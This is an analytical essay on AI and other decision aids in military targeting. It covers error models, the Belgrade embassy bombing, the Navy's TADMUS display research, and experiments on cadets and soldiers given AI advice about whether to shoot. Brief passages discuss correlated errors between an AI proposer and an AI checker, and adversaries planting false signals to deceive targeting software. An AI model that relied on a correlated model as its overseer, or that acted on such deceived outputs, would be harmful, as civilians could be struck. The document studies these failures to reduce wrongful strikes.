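Software that searches for targets can also propose wrong ones. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied software that helps find naval mines in sonar images. Designers set such software to a lenient threshold so that it misses few mines. That makes sense for mines, where a false alarm usually means a wasted search. If a force used the same setting to find people or buildings to attack, the software would propose more wrong targets, which the warning software would have to catch.

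### Why independent information matters more than the interface

The four quantities don't show whether the software flags the same wrong targets that the reviewer would have caught anyway. Suppose it flags 10 of the 20. If these are the 10 that the reviewer already stops, then *f* is 1, *u* is 0, and 10 wrongful strikes remain. If they are the other 10, and the reviewer acts on nine of the flags while still catching the first 10 unaided, only one wrongful strike remains. The software is equally accurate in both cases. This means *u* can be lower than *b* without any complacency, if the flags cover the easy cases and leave the hard ones.

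The software and the reviewer are most likely to miss the same errors when they use the same data. In the warehouse example, the target folder is older than the clinic, so software that searches only the folder will find nothing wrong, as the analyst did. This is the stale-data case in the table, with 12.4 wrongful strikes. An interface that made the reviewer act on every flag would reduce that number only to 12. If it also restored the reviewer's attention to unflagged targets, so that *u* returned to 0.5, the number would fall to 8. A new data source, such as a current register of clinics, might raise *s* from 0.2 to 0.6, which would reduce the number to 7.2 even with the old interface and the inattentive reviewer.

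The Belgrade bombing was a real case of shared bad data. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. Tenet explained that an intelligence officer had the street address and tried to locate the building on maps with a land-navigation method that gives only approximate positions. The officer mistakenly picked the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters. Staff then checked for embassies and other protected places nearby, but the Chinese embassy had moved in 1996 and every database still placed it at its old site, some four miles away. In a check Tenet called "circular", reviewers also compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry that another analyst had made from the same information.

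Software that automated these checks would have quickly and wrongly reported no protected sites in the area. American officials who had served in Belgrade knew that the embassy had moved, but nobody consulted them. Another intelligence officer, who learned of the target by chance, remembered seeing years earlier that the headquarters was a block away. Three days before the strike he phoned the task force in Naples about the discrepancy, but he didn't know that the building was on the target list. When he found out and called again, the aircraft was already on its way. A prompt could still have helped if it had stated how the first officer had found the location, for example "Position estimated from street maps. No independent confirmation." Tenet concluded that staff should state their confidence in a target's location and the evidence behind it.

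Experiments also suggest that an alarm helps less when it shares more of its information with the person using it. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) gave a person and an automatic alarm separate, partly shared or identical information about a system that could go wrong. The more information they shared, the worse they did together at telling normal from abnormal states. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was greater. Elvers and Elrif thought greater overlap was probably typical of real workplaces.

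Overlap can cause harm through double counting. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a person and an AI who each hold a set of clues. A person who allowed correctly for the shared clues would never do worse with the AI than alone, but one who treats the AI's view as independent counts those clues twice. If that person gives the AI full weight and already holds more than half of the AI's clues, a more capable AI can make their decisions worse. A larger AI that draws more clues at random from the same pool has, on average, the same degree of overlap, but training the AI to supply what the person lacks can improve their joint accuracy even if the AI alone gets no better.

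The paper's experimental data are a weak test of this danger because the overlap was fairly small. The 643 participants answered multiple-choice questions 21 percentage points more accurately with a chatbot's help, and their main error was giving the AI too little weight. Targeting staff who all work from one folder are likely to have much more overlap.

If one AI system proposes a target and another checks it, the two may also make the same errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared how people and two language models, Sonnet and Gemini, answered questions about AI safety. On a scale where 1 means identical errors, the correlation was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between people and a model. Those questions are very different from drone video, so the numbers will not transfer, but an army should measure this correlation for its own systems before it treats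 a second model as an independent check.

### More targets, more errors

The example so far assumes 1,000 targets. But decision-support software is also supposed to save time, which a force may use to attack more targets. If prompts and other tools let it process 3,000 targets and the same share are wrong, 60 will be wrong. If the prompts work as intended and the reviewer stops 82% of these, 10.8 wrongful strikes remain. That is more than the original 10, although the rate has fallen from 1% of proposed targets to 0.36%.

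The improvement disappears once the number of targets grows by a factor of more than (1 − *b*) divided by the share of wrong targets that still get through. Here that factor is 0.5 ÷ 0.18, or about 2.8. Beyond that point, a force could truthfully report that its error rate had fallen by almost two-thirds even though it was killing more people by mistake.

The real effect could be larger or smaller. Planners usually attack the best-supported targets first, so the additional ones may rest on weaker evidence and include more errors. Tripling the number of targets also raises the number of flags from 114 to 342, and without more staff each flag gets less attention, which would lower *f* and *u*. But if the force has a fixed list and gets through it sooner, the total does not rise. Some of the extra strikes might also destroy weapons that would otherwise have killed people. Whether a higher total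 affects the lawfulness of any single attack is a separate question.

### Costs the model leaves out

The inequality counts only wrongful strikes, so a reviewer who rejected every target would get a perfect score. If the reviewer in the example cancels a tenth of the valid targets that the software flags, about 10 lawful strikes do not happen. One of those targets might be a rocket launcher that fires on a town the next day. Checking all 114 flags would also take 38 hours, at 20 minutes each.

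That is a modest loss for a warehouse on a planned target list. But for a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, waiting can mean their own deaths if the missile is real. A mistaken warning about a valid target is then much more harmful, so the formula from Swets and colleagues gives a stricter threshold for warning. The same software should therefore have different settings for planned strikes and air defence.

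The model also treats the four quantities as fixed, although an enemy has reasons to change them. Fighters who learn that a red cross on a roof triggers a warning can paint one on an arms depot. The force then loses valid strikes, and its crews learn to ignore the symbol, so *f* falls for real hospitals too. An enemy could also plant false signals that make a civilian building look like a headquarters. If the reviewer and the software both depend on those signals, *s* and *b* fall together. Tests on data that contains no such deception would not reveal either weakness.

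## Decision aids tested on military crews before modern AI

After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. It ran for most of the 1990s and is probably the most direct attempt so far to design a display to reduce bias in decisions about whether to shoot. The researchers put naval officers in a simulated combat centre, recorded their mistakes, built a display to counter those mistakes and tested it on experienced crews.

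The programme also responded to the opposite error. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired missiles at the frigate USS Stark, whose captain had not believed it was a threat. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) names both cases as the impetus for the research. A display that merely discouraged crews from firing might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped the Stark. The designers therefore tried to give officers a more accurate picture of what was around them.

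### A simulated combat centre

The laboratory had six networked computers that imitated consoles on an Aegis cruiser, the same type of ship as the Vincennes. The research focused on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence under the captain. In early sessions, ordinary support teams at the other four consoles sometimes passed on information late, which made it hard to judge the two officers. Navy personnel working with the researchers later took over those consoles.

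A scenario lasted about 25 minutes and included 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that deserved attention, among many that did not. Typically, an aircraft or ship of unknown origin approached the crew's ship and ignored radio warnings. The setting was the Persian Gulf, where friendly, neutral and hostile countries all used Western equipment, so crews could not tell whose an aircraft was from its type. Other clues were just as ambiguous. For example, officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many fly in between. A full identification would draw on about a dozen such clues, and two or three are rarely enough.

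The scenarios also had no definite ending. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain that the suspicious aircraft flew away, as often happens at sea. Nobody could therefore score a decision to fire as right or wrong by its outcome. The researchers instead scored how crews gathered information, whether they followed the rules of engagement and how well they kept track of events. Failures in these tasks could plausibly cause wrongful strikes, but better scores are only indirect evidence that a display would prevent one.

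### What crews got wrong without help

In ten pilot sessions, observers recorded 148 errors. The most common was losing the tactical picture, which happened 33 times. In another 21 cases, a team member reported something and nobody acted on it, much as nobody in the Vincennes crew acted on the remark about a possible commercial aircraft. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant a hostile one.

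Crews also missed chances to test their beliefs. If a ship turns and an approaching aircraft turns to follow it, the captain learns something about the pilot's intentions. Hutchins and Kowalski saw only one team try this.

The main baseline experiment used six pairs of active-duty officers. Hutchins and colleagues counted only errors that could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment, and found 14 on average, ranging from nine to 22. The officers took only about half the actions the rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or to prepare a defence once the aircraft was close enough to attack.

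Officers improperly fired on an aircraft only twice. Both aircraft were Mirage fighters, and the researchers objected to the steps the officers had skipped beforehand, not necessarily to the decision to fire. So officers in the experiment made many mistakes that could contribute to a wrongful strike, but there was no clear case of one.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) traces the errors partly to memory. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Other errors looked like bias, with some officers keeping their first assessment of an aircraft regardless of what they learned later, or judging it by old intelligence and by what a different aircraft had done. A display can fix the memory problem by keeping the right number on the screen, but bias is harder to fix because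 an officer may see that number and explain it away.

### A display with evidence on both sides

The display's designers started from how officers make decisions. An analysis of 14 real incidents on Aegis cruisers found 103 judgements about what was going on. Officers made about 87% of them by recognising a pattern from experience, and the rest by building a story to explain conflicting facts. Once they had decided what they were facing, they almost always applied a familiar response, and they compared several options in only 5% of cases. Software that ranked possible responses would have come too late to correct the usual mistake, so the display concentrated on what the aircraft was and what it was doing.

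Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe six panels.

| Panel | What it showed | Error it was meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current speed, height and course, with a label of "threat" or "non-threat" | Misreading or mishearing data |
| Track history | A graph of the aircraft's past movement, with weapon ranges | Confusing a climb with a descent |
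| Response manager | Required actions, with the earliest and latest useful time for each | Forgetting a warning or a defence |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against an explanation, with the assumptions it needs | Keeping a first impression |
| Comparison to normal values | Whether each clue fitted a typical threat | Missing a mismatch |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent aircraft and ships, in order | Fixating on one of them |

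The "basis for assessment" panel addressed confirmation bias most directly. Suppose an aircraft in a commercial air corridor is approaching the ship and does not answer the radio. If an officer selected "threat" as the explanation, the panel would list the approach and the silence as supporting evidence and the aircraft's position in the corridor as evidence against. It would also list anything the officer had to assume, such as that the aircraft carries a weapon. Seeing that assumption could prompt the officer to have a nearby friendly aircraft check it. The officer could then select "non-threat" and see the same facts sorted for and against that explanation.

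Some evidence supported this approach. Hutchins and colleagues cite a study of Army intelligence analysts whose confirmation bias decreased when displays made uncertainty about the location of enemy units explicit. They also cite a study that found confirmation bias, among other biases, in trained naval personnel performing their normal air-defence duties, so training alone had evidently not removed it. But the panel could only list information the ship already had, and it worked from a fixed set of possible explanations. It would not have helped an officer if the ship's sensors were wrong or the aircraft fitted none of those explanations.

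The designers called all six panels status displays, meaning that they presented reasons and left the choice to the officer, but this description is generous. The label "threat" is already a judgement, and the response manager showed officers which action was due. Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that the response manager mixed status information with commands, but it also displayed the aircraft's current range beside each action, so officers could see why the action had become relevant. They could also call up the raw data for any aircraft, which officers in earlier trials had wanted before deciding to fire.

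A later project in Singapore illustrates how a display can redirect bias without removing it. *Countering Positive Confirmation Biases in Command Teams* (Chia, 2005) describes pilot sessions in which teams of four officers chose ten map squares for a drone to photograph. Without an aid, the teams' choices were biased, especially when one member dominated. The researchers then displayed the differences between the members' individual plans. Discussion became more focused, but members talked only about the differences and often ignored their reasons for the squares they agreed on. If all four had picked a square for a bad reason, the display made it less likely that anyone would notice. The researchers later designed a version that combined all the plans.

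### What the evaluation found

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the TADMUS display on eight expert crews. Each crew worked through two peacekeeping scenarios with its usual consoles and two with the display added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either setup. At set moments, they asked the captain and tactical action officer which aircraft and ships mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts judged whether each crew had taken the actions the rules of engagement required.

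| Measure | Result with the display |
|---|---|
| Critical aircraft and ships identified early and midway | More |
| Critical aircraft and ships identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings, and use of fire-control radar on threatening aircraft | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer |
| Share of conversation about critical aircraft and ships | No significant difference |

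The early improvement is the most useful result, because a crew that notices a critical aircraft sooner has more time to identify it. By the late stage, the aircraft may have been obvious to everyone. The reduction in conversation is also encouraging, since the Vincennes crew relied on shouted reports that were wrong. Crews with the display asked fewer questions about speed, height and identity, but just as many about an aircraft's position on the map, which the display did not show.

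The result for warnings is harder to interpret. Several experts suggested that captains with a better picture of the situation might reasonably wait, because issuing a warning or using fire-control radar can provoke the other side. That may be right, but it would fit almost any result. The researchers had predicted that crews with the display would take provocative actions later, but this measure showed no sign of that.

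Better defence against imminent threats is also more relevant to the Stark problem than to the Vincennes problem. Prompt defence makes a crew safer if the threat is real, but it could be the mistake if the aircraft is an airliner. The scenarios could not distinguish these cases, because no aircraft ever turned out to be a real threat or an airliner.

The evaluation provides even less evidence about the panel designed to reduce bias. Observers checked once a minute and found the captain or tactical action officer using the display about two-thirds of the time, but they mostly used the upper half, which held the track data and the response manager. The evidence panel was in the lower half. Officers said the panel helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. But Morrison and colleagues lacked the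 resources to measure what each panel contributed, so a plain graph of the aircraft's height might have produced most of the benefit. Testing whether listing contrary evidence reduces confirmation bias would require giving one group the full display and another the same display without the evidence panel.

Eight crews are also too few to measure rare events. The baseline experiment had two improper engagements in 24 runs. At that rate, the 16 runs without the display would produce one or two, and the 16 runs with it would produce about one if the display halved the rate. Chance alone could easily cause a larger difference. A standard calculation suggests that reliably detecting such a halving would take more than 500 runs in each condition.

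A laboratory also cannot fully reproduce the stress of a real engagement. Twenty-five minutes crowded with ambiguous aircraft gave the officers a heavy workload, and their errors show that they found it difficult. But they knew that no missile was coming and that nobody would die. They also knew to expect something suspicious, whereas a crew at sea may watch ordinary traffic for weeks first. It is unclear whether officers would still consult a panel of contrary evidence after it had made no difference for hundreds of aircraft.

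### Training and time pressure

TADMUS also tested whether crews could learn to cope better with the equipment they had. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analysed an experiment with twelve teams at two Navy schools. Some teams learned to notice when a colleague was overloaded, offer help and pass on information before being asked. Others had the same training, and their tactical action officer also gave regular summaries of the situation. A control group had neither the training nor the summaries.

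Observers scored each team before and after. The control group's average performance barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.58. Teams with the basic training rose from 3.56 to 4.28, and teams that also had summaries rose from 4.69 to 5.52. Teamwork scores followed a similar pattern. Performance gains were about the same for both kinds of training, so the summaries may have added little. The comparison is also uneven because the teams with summaries were the strongest before training. Scoring patterns differed between the two schools for no obvious reason. The analysis also treated each team's low-stress and high-stress results as independent, which makes the findings look more certain than they are.

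The summaries are a human form of prompt, and they could either help correct mistakes or reinforce them. They are meant to give everyone the same understanding of the situation, so that people need to speak up only when they know something that contradicts it. A junior operator might find it easier to correct a clear statement than a vague impression. But on the Vincennes, a summary such as "F-14, descending" could have made the false belief more persuasive. Green's scores measure coordination and the handling of each scenario, not how often a summary spread a mistake.

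The level of stress had no significant effect on either score. Experienced people may adapt well, the "high-stress" scenarios may not have been stressful enough, or the experiment, with only twelve teams, may have missed a moderate effect. Time pressure did have an effect in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* (Guo, Trueblood and Diederich, 2017), which asked people to choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble. Describing the sure option as money kept or money lost influenced choices more when people had to answer quickly. Gambling for money is very different from air defence, but the result suggests that the wording of a prompt may matter most when an officer has least time to think about it.

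In an Army experiment, training officers to doubt their conclusions did not reduce their confidence in their evaluations or make them oversensitive to new information (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*). This is some evidence against the objection that such training might make people hesitant, though steady confidence is only desirable if the evaluations are good.

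The Navy eventually planned to combine the display with training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a planned comparison of eight crews given both with eight given neither. Combining the two makes practical sense, but this design cannot show whether a gain comes from the software, the training or the combination. Five earlier crews had used the display without the training, mainly to refine the procedure. The researchers cut the full set of TADMUS courses from more than 12 hours to five and a half, including time for replaying scenarios on the display and discussing what the crew had missed. They also report that getting observers to agree on their scores had been a major challenge, which is a reason for caution about all the programme's results, since most of them depend on expert ratings.

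### When the aid is wrong

The TADMUS display presented simulated data that was ambiguous but seldom false. Its designers still preferred status information to recommendations, partly because of the effects a mistaken aid might have. They cited *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), which compared the two in a simulated air-defence task where participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some participants received information about the aircraft's identity, some a recommendation about what to do, and some both. All three kinds of aid helped when they were reliable. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered less among participants given only status information than among those given recommendations.

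A likely explanation is that a recommendation forces people to reason backwards. A careful officer who sees "engage" on a screen has to work out which facts would justify that and then check them, whereas one who sees "descending, no reply to radio" starts from the facts and may notice that one of them is wrong. The officer can also reject one doubtful fact and keep the rest, but has to accept or refuse a recommendation as a whole.

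*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) found a similar pattern among pilots. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can require opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges the problem may make it worse. The experiment divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had a display of the icing condition, another had a display that recommended how to respond, and the third had no aid. Accurate information of either kind helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made both groups perform worse than the pilots without an aid, and the harm was greater with recommendations and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

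Wrong status information can mislead people as much as bad advice if they have no other way to check it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a classification, "anti-radiation missile", without any instruction to fire. A rule that software may describe but not recommend would have made no difference in a case like that.

The third experiment is closer to targeting. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people decide which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One aid only organised the relevant data, while three others offered recommendations in different forms. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the aids were right, people decided faster. At 80% reliability, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong data did. At 60%, both kinds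 of mistake reduced accuracy.

It seems odd that the advantage of status information was clearer with the better aid. One possible reason is that people become complacent with a fairly reliable adviser and miss its occasional mistakes. This especially matters for targeting because no armed force would knowingly buy an aid that was right only 60% of the time. The aids it does buy will probably be good enough for people to trust, but may still be wrong in unusual cases, such as a clinic in a former weapons store.

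All three experiments support the inference that a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong status information. Recommendations could still lead to fewer errors overall if the aid is right often enough. As an invented example, suppose people decide correctly 95% of the time after a good recommendation and 60% after a bad one, compared with 90% and 75% for good and bad status information. Recommendations would then produce fewer errors whenever the aid was right more than 75% of the time. The choice depends on how much more a good recommendation helps, how often the aid is wrong, and whether its mistakes occur in the cases with the most serious consequences.

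The samples are small, and none of the three tasks matches the clinic problem. The pilots had to diagnose a fault in their own aircraft. The people in the 2007 experiment assigned units to targets already known to be hostile, so a bad choice wasted effort but did not hit a civilian. None of the experiments tested a prompt that can only recommend caution. A false "check before approval" may delay a strike by half an hour, whereas a false "engage" can kill someone. The finding is therefore a better argument against software that proposes strikes than against software that can only recommend a pause.

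### Friend-or-foe aids and stated reliability

Infantry face a similar problem with devices that identify friendly soldiers much as IFF identifies friendly aircraft. A target that sends back a reply is very probably a friend, but without a reply the device can report only "unknown", because the target may be an enemy, a friend with broken equipment or a civilian who never had any.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had volunteers use such an aid to decide whether to shoot in a simulated combat task, and told some of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately to the aid's reliability than those who had to work it out from experience. This is more hopeful than Bartlett and McCarley's finding that displaying the strength of an aid's evidence did not improve decisions.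 But a soldier can learn an overall reliability figure before a mission and plan around it, while a confidence score has to be interpreted separately for each target.

An army could also tell its soldiers how often "unknown" means an enemy, but that figure would be much harder to get right. The researchers controlled it in the laboratory, whereas in a real operation it depends on who is in the area. The share of people without a working device who are enemy fighters might be nine in ten on a front line without civilians and one in ten in a town full of them, even though the device works equally well in both places. A soldier who relied on the first figure in the town would be more dangerous than one who had no figure. A useful prompt would have to describe the present location, for example "No reply. Many civilians in this area", and somebody would have to keep that information up to date.

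## Experiments with cadets and soldiers who receive AI advice

Most of the naval and pilot experiments used aids that predate modern machine learning. More recently, several teams have tested how cadets, trainee officers and serving soldiers respond to advice that appears to come from AI. Participants deferred to the advice less than writers on military law and ethics often predict, and in some cases not at all. Those writers expect automation bias, in which military personnel approve whatever the software recommends.

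Two of the experiments recorded whether people made mistakes, while others recorded how many strikes people approved or how much they said they trusted a system. The latter measures are weaker evidence about error, because an officer can distrust AI in general and still fail to notice its mistake about a particular target.

### Following wrong advice about aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Cadets learned three features to look for (wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape) and practised on five aircraft with no time limit. They then classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the picture obscured.

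After each answer, cadets usually received a message with a second opinion from an AI or a human analyst. The message described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was wrong in half of the versions. Cadets could then keep or change their answer. In a control condition, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

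| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The table gives two rates for the same mistake because the denominators differ. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it, which is close to the paper's figure of 516. The 3.9% rate is therefore a share of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Dividing the 20 mistakes by half of 516 gives about 8%, and the same calculation for the public gives 18%. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that used only rounds with wrong advice, so they better measure how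 often wrong advice changes somebody's mind. They are still a little low, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no correct answer to abandon.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds included right advice, then 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused it almost nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes cadets who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them. The paper describes a selection of rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals are too large for that. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the advice. The cadets also changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI, so the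 experiment doesn't show that their reluctance to switch came from a bias against algorithms.

The paper also cites the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, on the grounds that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Fogarty's inquiry contradicts this, since Aegis could not recognise aircraft types.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, may explain why wrong advice misled cadets less often. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample and were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. But the statistical model showed no detectable link between participants' background in AI and their chance of following wrong advice. If education about AI had protected the cadets, the better-informed participants would likely have made fewer of these mistakes.

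Skill at the task is another possible explanation. During practice, cadets classified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. The cadets still did better after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill.

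The three years between the two surveys also complicate the comparison, because many people began using AI tools in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. People's ability to identify aircraft may not have changed, but three years of using chatbots whose wrong answers sound confident could change how they treat a machine's advice. Repeating the public survey now would help separate the effect of military training from the effect of the survey date.

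The direction of a mistake also matters in targeting. Changing "friendly" to "enemy" on bad advice may cause a wrongful strike, while changing "enemy" to "friendly" may let an attacker through. The published results combine the two kinds of change, so they cannot show how cadets would respond to a caution-only prompt, which in this task would be advice that an aircraft marked as an enemy is really a friend.

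The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. These errors occur when people miss a mistake because the software gave no warning. In the model with 1,000 targets, this complacency was one of the main reasons good warning software could fail to reduce wrongful strikes.

### Labels on video in a decision to shoot

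An Australian experiment resembled a decision to use force more closely. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and others asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched clips of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

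In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera, dressed as a soldier or a civilian. In the other, a man or woman walked past carrying a gun or a phone. Each trainee saw 12 clips. Some had no labels, and others had labels in the style of Athena AI, a commercial system that marks objects on video. The labels were wrong in half of the labelled clips. A decision counted as correct if the trainee shot an armed person or spared an unarmed one.

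*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) reports the same experiment in more detail. In the first round, 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

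The table gives the estimated effect of labels in each setting, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means more correct decisions. As a rough rule, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error.

| Object carried | Footage | Correct label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera | Clear | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.21) |
| Rifle or camera | Blurred | 0.14 (0.30) | −0.55 (0.31) |
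| Gun or phone | Clear | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.15 (0.34) |
| Gun or phone | Blurred | −0.27 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.43) |

None of these estimates is statistically significant, but they are too imprecise to show that labels have no effect. For the clear clips with a gun or phone, the researchers calculate that replacing a wrong label with a correct one would raise the chance of a correct decision from about 92% to 96%. That would cut mistakes by more than half, a useful gain for an army, but the experiment could not distinguish it from chance. The range of plausible effects is even wider for the blurred clips with a rifle or camera. Under the paper's conversion method, trainees in one typical case made correct decisions about 87% of the time with a wrong label. With a correct label, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

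The object in the person's hand mattered far more. In the clear footage, when a person in military clothing had a wrong label, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if the person held a camera. Most trainees would therefore have shot that person when the object was a camera. In the blurred footage, the figure for the camera was 20%. The researchers blame the camera's unusual shape, which they chose because soldiers encounter unfamiliar objects. They also interpret some of their percentages as a sign that trainees tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

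So there were many wrongful shootings that a good label might have prevented, at least in the clips with a camera. But the statistical model estimated one average effect of labels across armed and unarmed people. A correct label could stop a gunner from mistakenly shooting someone with a camera, but it adds little to what the gunner already believes about someone with a rifle. If labels helped only with cameras, the average would hide part of the benefit. An analysis of the camera clips alone would be more relevant to wrongful strikes than the overall result.

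### Why trainees may have ignored the labels

The researchers told the trainees beforehand that the labels could be wrong. Many participants said afterwards that they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake, even though later labels might be correct. So many labels were wrong that ignoring them all was reasonable. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose testing a system that is right 80% of the time, which would give people more reason to pay attention to the labels.

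The trainees' own accounts suggest that the labels did sometimes affect them. In the blurred footage, they said correct labels had influenced their decision positively in 38% of cases, and incorrect labels had influenced it negatively in 45%. But they also reported a positive influence from 22% of incorrect labels and a negative influence from 25% of correct ones. The researchers think people liked labels that agreed with their own judgement and disliked those that contradicted it, whether or not the labels were accurate. This fits the ICRC's concern that people rely most on a machine when its output matches what they expect.

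Most trainees felt they had decided correctly even when they had not, and confidence was higher with the blurred footage than with the clear footage. This confidence made the problem worse, because a gunner who is sure that a camera is a rifle has no obvious reason to consult a label. A prompt might have to interrupt that gunner to have any effect, which is one reason researchers have tested designs that force people to reflect.

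An earlier pilot study by the same team had suggested that labels had some influence, so Dobos and colleagues warn against concluding that vision AI will make no difference in battle. A label can mislead soldiers or save lives only if soldiers pay attention to it. Enthusiasts and critics both assume that they will, and the team presents its result as a challenge to that assumption.

### Approving strikes from AI or human intelligence

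Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross ran the two largest experiments, with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel in total. They reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on the participants. They published the results as *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* (2026).

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that this difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and that more detailed information eliminated it. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations. His summary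 gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it can't be used to estimate how many strikes a similar preference would prevent in a war.

The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, presents the result as strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human advice over AI advice, so it doesn't settle whether people reject bad advice. For example, an officer who approved 90% of wrong targets from human intelligence and 80% of wrong targets from AI would appear averse to algorithms while still accepting most of the AI's mistakes.

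Approval rates alone also cannot show whether a system leads to fewer errors. To measure errors, some scenarios would need a correct answer known to the researchers but not the participants, such as a warehouse that had become a clinic. The published abstract and Shereshevsky's summary report willingness to approve strikes but give no score for accuracy. As an invented example, suppose that officers review 100 proposed strikes, five of them on wrong targets, and approve 80 when the source is human but 60 when it is AI. If all 20 extra refusals concern valid targets, the officers' scepticism has blocked 20 lawful strikes without preventing any wrongful ones. If the extra refusals include four of the five wrong targets, the scepticism has been very valuable because it prevented four wrongful strikes.

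The result about collateral damage is also ambiguous. A participant may refuse a strike because many civilians live nearby while still accepting that the target is a weapons store, so such refusals do not show that people recognised mistaken targets.

Detailed source data may likewise help or mislead. A commenter on Schneier's blog who had read the article describes strike scenarios with three points of source data. Those points are useful status information if they let an officer notice that the only photograph is four years old. But if they only make a recommendation look well founded, they could increase approvals of both right and wrong targets. According to the abstract, explanatory features encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow. Researchers could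 distinguish these effects by planting an error in half of the scenarios and testing whether the extra details made participants more likely to find it.

The same commenter reports that approvals were more common among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. This account of the article's results is second-hand, but it would fit the finding that attitudes towards strangers affect people's willingness to bomb. A prompt that changes an officer's view of the software might have little effect on their attitude towards the people in the building.

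### Trust and the wording of advice

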